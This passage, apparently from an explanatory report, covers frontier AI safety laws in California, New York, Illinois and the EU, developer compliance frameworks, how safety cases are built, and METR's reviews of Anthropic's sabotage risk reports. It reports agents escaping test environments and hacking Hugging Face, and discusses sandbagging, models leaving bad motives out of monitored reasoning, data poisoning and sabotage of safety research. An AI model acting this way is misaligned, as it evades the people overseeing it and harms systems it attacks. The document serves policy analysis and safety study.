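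The remedies also differ, since SB 53 offers only a fine for breaking a framework. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repay improperly obtained money and give up any profits from those practices. A court order to change how OpenAI contains its test models would probably matter more to the public than a million-dollar fine.

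Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint says the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the complaint is right, the only official who can enforce SB 53 has had trouble finding out what happened.

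### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July. The New York and Illinois laws use California's computing and revenue thresholds and much of its wording. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the similarities between the California and New York laws more important than the differences, which they call minor but meaningful.

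| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
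| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by putting off a decision about whether one did. But both states copied California's definition of an incident. If the Hugging Face attack was not an incident under that definition, as California concluded, New York and Illinois would not have required a report on it, despite their shorter deadline.

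The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no audit requirement. The legislature initially passed one, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York goes further than California in two ways. Its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each of the ten matters. The new office can also write regulations, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements for companies. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power.

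Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 2027, but the framework and audit duties start only in 2028. From then on, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law's section on frameworks. That section requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the auditor must check whether they do. The section also covers release reports and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the audit need not cover it.

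The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report has to describe:

- whether the company "substantially complied", with any material deviations and the reasons for them
- the company's internal controls, in detail
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

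Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the evidence the company considers most sensitive.

The Illinois law does not require the auditor to judge whether a compliant company's models are safe. Akerman, a law firm, compares the law to federal securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the Illinois law also requires a company to do what its disclosure promises.

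### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not directly require a developer to follow its own framework. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it adequately. These duties apply whether or not the company has signed the Code of Practice. They also cover more models than the American laws do, because the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the American one, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

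Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet these duties, while other companies have to show the European Commission that their alternative is adequate. Signatories commit to writing a framework and carrying it out, so one that ignores its framework loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act itself before it could fine the company for one.

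The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model for that purpose. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. It can therefore check a developer's claims directly, which neither California's nor New York's reporting office can do under its state's framework law.

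Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers those tests. If they are right, EU law has a gap similar to California's.

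### A federal draft

In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would require independent third-party assessment nationwide, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The Center contrasts this with the EU, which relies on manufacturers to declare that their own products conform. The contrast is weaker for frontier models, because the EU regulates them separately from ordinary products and the Code asks signatories to use outside evaluators.

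The proposal remains a draft, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A federal law could also weaken the existing rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois will let developers comply with a suitable federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

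### The companies' compliance documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded by publishing a second framework alongside the one they already had. This has legal consequences because SB 53 requires a company to follow the document that serves as its framework under the statute.

For OpenAI, that document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It is also the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The two documents overlap, and OpenAI says that together they set out its practices.

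The governance framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three have three tiers each. For weapons, a Tier 1 model adds little to what search engines offer, or gives minor help to experts. Tier 2 closely matches the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold for help to novices. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could engineer a biological one from start to finish without human intervention. This tier closely matches the "Critical" threshold in the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

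The cyberattack tiers range from assisting with publicly known methods to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The loss-of-control tiers depend on how well a model works alone and evades monitoring. A Tier 2 model performs broadly like an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

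The EU Code calls for measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, as it does for other risks, but none have been worked out. OpenAI considers its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which depend on what many users do over time. But because OpenAI has not set a threshold, an auditor probably could not check whether a model had crossed one.

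If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its justification and the circumstances in which it might no longer hold, as the EU Code requires. This record draws on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or similar reports, but does not specifically promise to publish the justification.

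The Preparedness Framework is stricter in one important respect, because it commits OpenAI to withhold a "High" model until the safeguards are sufficient. The governance framework does not attach particular safeguards to any tier. Under it, OpenAI reviews the tiers, allows a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The Preparedness Framework's commitment is therefore easier to test, but the attorney general would have difficulty using the duty to comply to enforce a commitment that appears only there. The ban on misleading statements might still help, because it covers what a developer tells people about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

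Some commitments in OpenAI's governance framework are easy to check, such as assessing the framework at least every 12 months and publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Others are almost impossible to break because they are worded so loosely. For example, the company "may" seek input from outside experts, so it would still comply with the framework if it never consulted any.

The assessment process is also limited in scope, applying to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, with respect to the risk that they circumvent oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. According to Constantin, OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules because of the attack.

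Anthropic divides its documents in much the same way. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control. It too grades models by capability tier. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic thinks good practice should be. The regular risk reports and outside review of procedures are commitments under that policy, so Anthropic could presumably abandon them without violating SB 53, unless its compliance framework also contains them.

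A company may have a legitimate reason to keep two documents. A voluntary policy can be more ambitious if a missed deadline does not expose the company to a lawsuit, and a company that had to choose one document might well choose the weaker one. Readers need to know which document a promise appears in before they conclude that it is legally binding.

### Letting companies write the rules

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach behind SB 53. It argues that AI changes so quickly that legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies also have much of the relevant expertise. The state should therefore trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use this evidence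 to write better laws.

One advantage of this approach is that a company can revise its framework within weeks, much faster than a legislature can usually amend a statute. The disclosures are also useful outside lawsuits. Legislators who read several published frameworks can see which companies set thresholds for cyberattacks, and could later require all companies to do so.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks may make their promises more reliable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to run 20 tests before each release and to have an outside laboratory repeat five of them. If it runs only 19, it becomes liable for up to $1 million. A competitor that promises "appropriate" tests and runs three is probably not liable. The law punishes the more careful company, and lawyers at both companies will notice that vague promises carry less legal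 risk.

Supporters can reply that even a thin framework is public, so journalists and customers can compare it with those of rival companies. The attorney general could also argue that a framework with too little content does not describe the company's approach, and so fails the duty to publish. But the statute sets no minimum level of detail, and a court might well accept a framework that covers all ten matters in general terms. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in carrying out the law.

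They also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

For now, the state mostly has to check companies' claims against the companies' own summaries and whatever employees report. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the matter, and the report discloses the moves.

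New York may be best placed to deal with vague commitments. Its new office can make regulations and could plausibly use that power to define "in detail", for instance by requiring a measurable threshold for every risk. Companies would still choose the numbers, but they would find it harder to publish a framework that nobody could show they had broken.

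## How is a safety case built?

A model may be unsafe even if it stays below a measurable threshold. In a safety case, the developer has to show, in steps other people can check, how its test results support the conclusion that the risk is low enough.

### Origins

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally given companies specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the system as a whole, Buhl and colleagues write. For example, a refinery might follow every rule on pipes and valves and still explode from a combination of faults that no rule covered.

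A safety case requires the operator to show that its plant is safe, using whatever methods suit that plant. Operators of nuclear power stations, petrochemical installations and railways often need a regulator to approve their safety case before they get a licence. The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not require developers to get such approval before releasing an AI model.

There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and such evidence is hard to collect because these accidents are rare. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners nevertheless consider safety cases effective.

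### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define "safe enough". They must concern outcomes, so "we tested the model with the best available methods" would not qualify. Other industries often set an upper limit, above which risk is unacceptable, and a lower limit, below which it needs no further work. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Early AI safety cases will probably have cruder objectives, such as keeping a model below a capability threshold.

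The arguments break an objective into smaller claims that together imply it. A reviewer has to check whether the smaller claims, if all true, would establish the objective, and then whether they are true.

Evidence can include test results, expert judgements, mathematical models and records of a company's procedures. A reviewer does not have to repeat every test, but might rerun a few to check the results.

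The scope sets out the conditions under which the case is valid, including the exact system, its safeguards, who can use it and for how long. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, as well as some further training. Once the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. Scope is harder to define for a chatbot than for a power station because users can ask a chatbot to do almost anything.

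### Drawing the argument

Safety engineers usually draw their arguments as diagrams. The simpler of the two common notations is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE. A claim is a statement about the world, and evidence is the material that supports it. In CAE, an "argument" is only the link between evidence and a claim, or between one claim and another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes this link as a rule.

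A safety case relies mainly on two kinds of link between claims: decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, the writer might replace "the model cannot hack" with "the model fails our hacking exam". This substitution works only if the exam resembles real hacking. The writer records that assumption next to the link as a side-claim, so reviewers can challenge it.

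Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has goals, strategies and solutions where CAE has claims, arguments and evidence. It also has separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

The small inability argument below, written in CAE, simplifies a template from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

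```
CLAIM: Releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk
       from conventional cyberattacks
 |
 ARGUMENT: split the claim into four parts
 |   Side-claim: if all four are true, the model cannot
 |   give attackers dangerous help
 |
 +-- 1. The developer has covered the threats that matter
 |      Evidence: threat study, checked by outside experts
 |
 +-- 2. The test tasks represent those threats
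 |      Evidence: trials with people of known skill
 |
 +-- 3. The testers drew out the model's full ability
 |      Evidence: records of prompting and extra training
 |      Defeater: attackers may have better training data
 |
 +-- 4. The model scored below the threshold
        Evidence: test results, checked by a second team
```

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. A table of scores in a system card supports only sub-claim 4, so a sceptic who accepts every score can still reject the conclusion by disputing one of the other three sub-claims.

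### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond.

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The model might be dangerous if anyone could use it freely, but safeguards such as monitoring prevent the harm.
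- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The model could cause harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says that the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser vouches for the model.

Control arguments can also rest on a developer's oversight of an untrusted model. For a trustworthiness argument, the developer must show that a model's good behaviour in tests will continue after release. This is difficult because a rare input might trigger bad behaviour that the tests missed, or the model might be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Deferring to an AI adviser first requires a trustworthiness argument for that adviser.

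Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. Inability arguments come first because they are the simplest and best understood. To make one, the developer identifies strategies for causing harm, designs safe "proxy tasks" that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do, and shows that the model fails them even after further training. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable while in use, and that its testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be.

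Clymer and colleagues rate such tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but not for very capable models. They expect that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would also have some of the dangerous abilities. Some companies' models can already carry out serious cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown flaw, so nobody could honestly argue that the models behind them lack this ability.

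The structure is still useful, partly because developers can make inability arguments about other risks and weaker models. A control argument also includes an inability argument, since the developer has to show that users and the model cannot get around the safeguards.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues begin their safety case template with the claim that the whole system poses no unacceptable risk. They divide this claim into risk areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. To justify the division, they must also claim that no important area is missing and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template then develops only the argument about cyberattacks.

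The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' safety case contains no numerical risk limit. They thought it more honest to leave one out, because a number would imply that someone can calculate the risk from test scores.

The developer next separates conventional attacks from novel ones. It can test only for methods that people already understand, so for novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This approach will not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

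**Risk models.** The developer then describes specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer claims that the model would not raise this person's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

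Developers should test at least the easiest threats, on the theory that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible but not certain, since a model might be of little use to beginners and still save an expert weeks of work. The template also measures help by whether an attacker reaches a higher skill level, so a model would pass even if it let a data analyst attempt a hundred times as many crude attacks at the same skill level. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and leave the volume of attacks to future research.

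The proxy tasks in the example are two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A computer can mark the answer by checking whether the model found the string.

To set the pass mark, the developer ideally gives the same exercises to people at each level of skill. If apprentices typically solve 40 out of 100, a model that solves 45 passes the mark for that level. But volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals, so the baseline may be too low. A company in a hurry to release its model also has a reason to choose exercises that the model does badly on. Outside experts can reduce that problem by checking the selection.

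In testing, the model can attempt the exercises alone or with occasional hints from a person. The developer can also run a trial with human participants, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. Automated tests cover a threat that such trials can miss, in which an attacker with some technical skill builds an agent around the model and lets it work alone.

The claim at the bottom of the tree is a test result that a reviewer can check directly, namely that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline in a given setting. A second reviewer looks for mistakes in how the developer ran or interpreted the test.

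A low score can still be misleading if the testers didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. To rule out both, testers can train the model further on examples of successful solutions and see whether its score jumps. This is good evidence, but the examples may not suit the way the model solves problems, and a hostile government may have a better private collection. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively to allow for these gaps. For example, if apprentices solve 40 exercises, a cautious developer might treat 25 as the limit.

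### Putting numbers on the argument

A reviewer will usually be more confident in some of the template's claims than in others. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) assigns probabilities to such claims and combines the probabilities. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems in general.

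Suppose a reviewer has these levels of confidence in the four parts of the argument above:

| Sub-claim | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has covered the threats that matter | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The tasks represent those threats | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The model scored below the threshold | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The argument works only if all four are true. If they are independent, the probability of that is

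0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.75.

They are probably not independent. A team short of time might both write poor tasks and do a poor job of drawing out the model's ability. Without knowing how the doubts are related, the reviewer can still calculate limits. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, which is 0.27, so the chance that all four are true is at least 0.73. It also cannot exceed the confidence in the weakest sub-claim, which is 0.90. The true figure is near 0.73 if the possible failures hardly ever coincide, and near 0.90 if they nearly always do. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption behind the lower limit, but the limit holds without it.)

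Each number in the table is high, yet there may be a one in four chance that the argument is flawed. To reach 0.95 confidence overall with four equally strong, independent sub-claims, the reviewer would need about 0.987 in each. Barrett and colleagues found that each of the seven components in a fragment of a cyber case would need about 0.993, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

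These figures describe confidence in the argument, not the probability that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are.

A safety case can reach a true conclusion even if its argument is flawed. Suppose that when one of the four sub-claims is false, the model still turns out to be safe 80% of the time, perhaps because few attackers try to use it. The probability that the model is safe is then about 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95. The argument doesn't support the 80% figure, so a developer that relied on it would need to defend it separately.

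Doubt about a safety case's argument can make the estimated risk much higher than the case claims. For example, a safety case might conclude that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million. A reviewer might have 0.75 confidence in the argument and think the chance could be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. Almost all of the overall risk then comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the overall chance is roughly 0.25 × 0.001, or one in 4,000, which is 2,500 times the claimed figure.

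The probabilities in a safety case have no obvious source. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned roles such as economist and futurist. The copies gave estimates and revised them after receiving a summary of the panel's answers, for up to five rounds. On 100 past forecasting questions, their probabilities were somewhat more accurate than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then gave a 67% probability to the objection that developers have incentives against shutting a model down. Repeated runs produced similar answers, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right.

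Many practitioners distrust such numbers. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive opinion. Being thorough also lowers the score, because every additional claim that carries any doubt reduces the total. A developer could raise its score by leaving an awkward assumption out of the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to adjust the result for this, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of opinion.

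The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on. In the example, removing all doubt about the scores would raise the total only from 0.75 to 0.77, while improving the tasks until the reviewer had 0.98 confidence in them would raise it to 0.82. The developer should therefore write better tasks instead of rerunning the old ones.

A reviewer should also ask how much each piece of evidence changed their confidence in a claim. If the reviewer was 88% confident that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability, and the testing records raised this to 90%, they added two percentage points. Further evidence helps most when it differs in kind from the first and would be unlikely if the claim were false. Another 50 exercises of the same type may add little, while an attempt by an outside team using its own methods could add a lot.

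### Defeaters

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a student with no security training using the model to break into a realistic copy of a water company's network. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as the possibility that the marking software rejected correct answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim, as when all the exercises involve websites but the infrastructure runs on industrial controllers.

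In one example, a developer claims that it could take its model offline within seven days of a novel attack, because it would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more and shut the model down within one more. The claim depends on a side-claim that there would be no delay between these steps. The developer cites a successful drill as evidence for the last step. One defeater is that attacks sometimes go unnoticed for long periods. Another is that the drill may not be representative, because executives might not follow the emergency procedure when a real shutdown would cost them money.

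The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI says it did not notice itself, shows that the doubt about detection is reasonable.

The developer can respond to a defeater by showing that it is wrong, or by changing the system or the argument. A minor doubt that remains can be accepted as a residual risk, but somebody has to assess it and take responsibility for accepting it. Until the developer has dealt with a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it, including the top claim, count as unsupported, although the system may still be safe.

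Some engineers measure their confidence in a safety case by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of the form "x out of y", where y is the number of defeaters identified and x is the number resolved. This avoids invented probabilities, but a score of nine out of ten could mean that the developer resolved nine trivial defeaters and left the serious one. Engineers often describe their confidence in words instead. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), in many situations they reduce the doubts until they no longer judge them significant, and then call their confidence "adequate".

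*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence by looking separately at the positive case, the case against it and the doubts that remain. They do not believe any single measurement can capture confidence.

### When the model or its use changes

A safety case that is sound at release can be wrong six months later, even if the model's weights haven't changed. Somebody may have found a new way around the filters, or built software that lets the model work on a task for much longer. The developer may have given the model internet access or opened it to a million more users. Each change can falsify a particular claim in the tree, and the tree shows which conclusions depend on that claim.

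Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers choose indicators in advance and track them after release. If the case depends on a model refusing 99% of certain requests, the developer should measure how often it refuses them in practice. The developer should also decide which events, such as the discovery of a new way past safeguards, require revising the case. Clymer and colleagues would add an expiry date, after which the developer could keep the system in use only by having it reassessed. They would also have outside auditors monitor whether the case still holds, and withdraw approval if it does not.

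Developers can begin a safety case well before release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a case for a coding agent at a fictional company, RobotCorp, which is deciding whether to fund more work on the agent. The case concludes that RobotCorp could later argue that the agent is safe to deploy, if it puts the specified controls in place and the evidence turns out as required. A manager can then see what is missing while there is still time to change the design.

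### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin designing a system, and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the rest and record who accepted the remaining risk. In their view, the AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy, and on arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it.

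They compare this with aviation. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The equivalent for AI would include decisions about which dangerous material to remove from the training data and which training methods to avoid. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own GSN case for the hazards of deceptive models and of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They divide the arguments into development, deployment and the period afterwards.

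They also point out that the main justification for using safety cases in AI is their record in other industries. If AI researchers leave out the methods that produced that record, the justification fails.

One of their complaints is that, in the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues cite monitoring and emergency procedures as evidence that a model poses no risk of novel attacks, but give no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. This is a fair criticism, since a company can have excellent monitoring and still respond too slowly. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example supplies some of the missing steps but also raises new doubts.

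The broader complaint is only partly fair. Buhl and colleagues had already recommended that developers start a safety case during development, use it to choose safeguards and update it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief. The complaint applies better to the worked examples than to the recommendations, because most of the examples, including the cyber template, concern deployment.

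AI researchers can also reply that they have to rely on tests more than aircraft engineers do. An engineer can often explain why a design choice makes an engine safer, but nobody understands frontier models well enough to predict reliably which abilities a training decision will produce. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from their field may not transfer. Developers should still record their training decisions and the reasons for them, which would take little effort and give reviewers something to examine besides scores.

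### Bias and paperwork

Older worries about safety cases also apply to AI. People who write a safety case for their own company want it to succeed, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases would harm developers' thinking. He prefers risk reports, such as those Anthropic now publishes.

The usual response is to have someone argue against the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a documented search for defeaters and, where useful, a "countercase", a full argument that the top claim is false. Barrett and colleagues propose successive rounds of criticism by the safety case's authors, by colleagues who did not work on it and by outsiders. They compare the case's authors to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as there is a competent prosecutor. In one example they cite,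 outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

The other worry is that writing a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led a review that criticised this kind of "paper safety". He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea by recommending that independent experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, so that a regulator can consider both.

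Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point is much evidence on whether a second document by a different team would help with AI. Their own remedy for paper safety is a safety case that reflects the risk management engineers actually do throughout development. They think this also answers much of Greenblatt's objection, because the main work would then be gathering evidence about risks.

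The two remedies are compatible, but an opposing team needs a way to get evidence as well as a different bias. A prosecutor can compel witnesses to produce documents, while an outside critic of an AI safety case usually has to work with whatever the developer agrees to share.

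## What happened when outsiders reviewed real safety arguments?

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's safety arguments since 2025, each time with some access to unpublished material. None was a full safety case, but each argued, much as a safety case does, that some risk was very low. Each time, METR agreed with the conclusion but found significant faults in the reasoning. In the third review, it decided the argument did not adequately support the conclusion.

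METR was judging Anthropic's reasoning, so these were not compliance reviews.

### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It considered nine ways a model might do the damage, such as doing deliberately poor work on safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises the three general reasons Anthropic gave for thinking that Opus 4 would not manage any of them:

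- It was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the first two are inability arguments and the last is a trustworthiness argument.

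METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also saw sample data from the company's tests of the model's behaviour and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would help people misuse models, or that was commercially sensitive and not of enough public benefit to release. The redactions were small and covered technical details of training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research. METR thought they were reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked all of them in the public version. Readers of that version have no other way to know whether anything else was removed.

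As part of the review, METR used a questionnaire to ask Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Several assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them, which would make the monitoring less informative.

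Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published an account of how it had dealt with the problem. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who accepted it would have repeated the mistake and made it seem independently confirmed.

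The episode also supported one of METR's main disagreements with the report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR objected that leaving a bad motive out of the written reasoning may not be complex. A model could learn to do this in training, and might also learn to recognise tests that way. METR thought this was unlikely to matter for a model as limited as Opus 4, and agreed that the risk was low.

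An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. The counts fell largely because of Anthropic's revisions, though METR also added some new issues.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's policy in early 2026 required a written argument about misalignment only for models that had passed a certain threshold in automating AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed it, but conceded that the possibility was getting hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write sabotage reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. METR officially began its review the next day.

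The main claim was again that the risk was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of the internal team's critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic said that four of the redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR accepted all five, with minor objections. It said that one of the "intellectual property" passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

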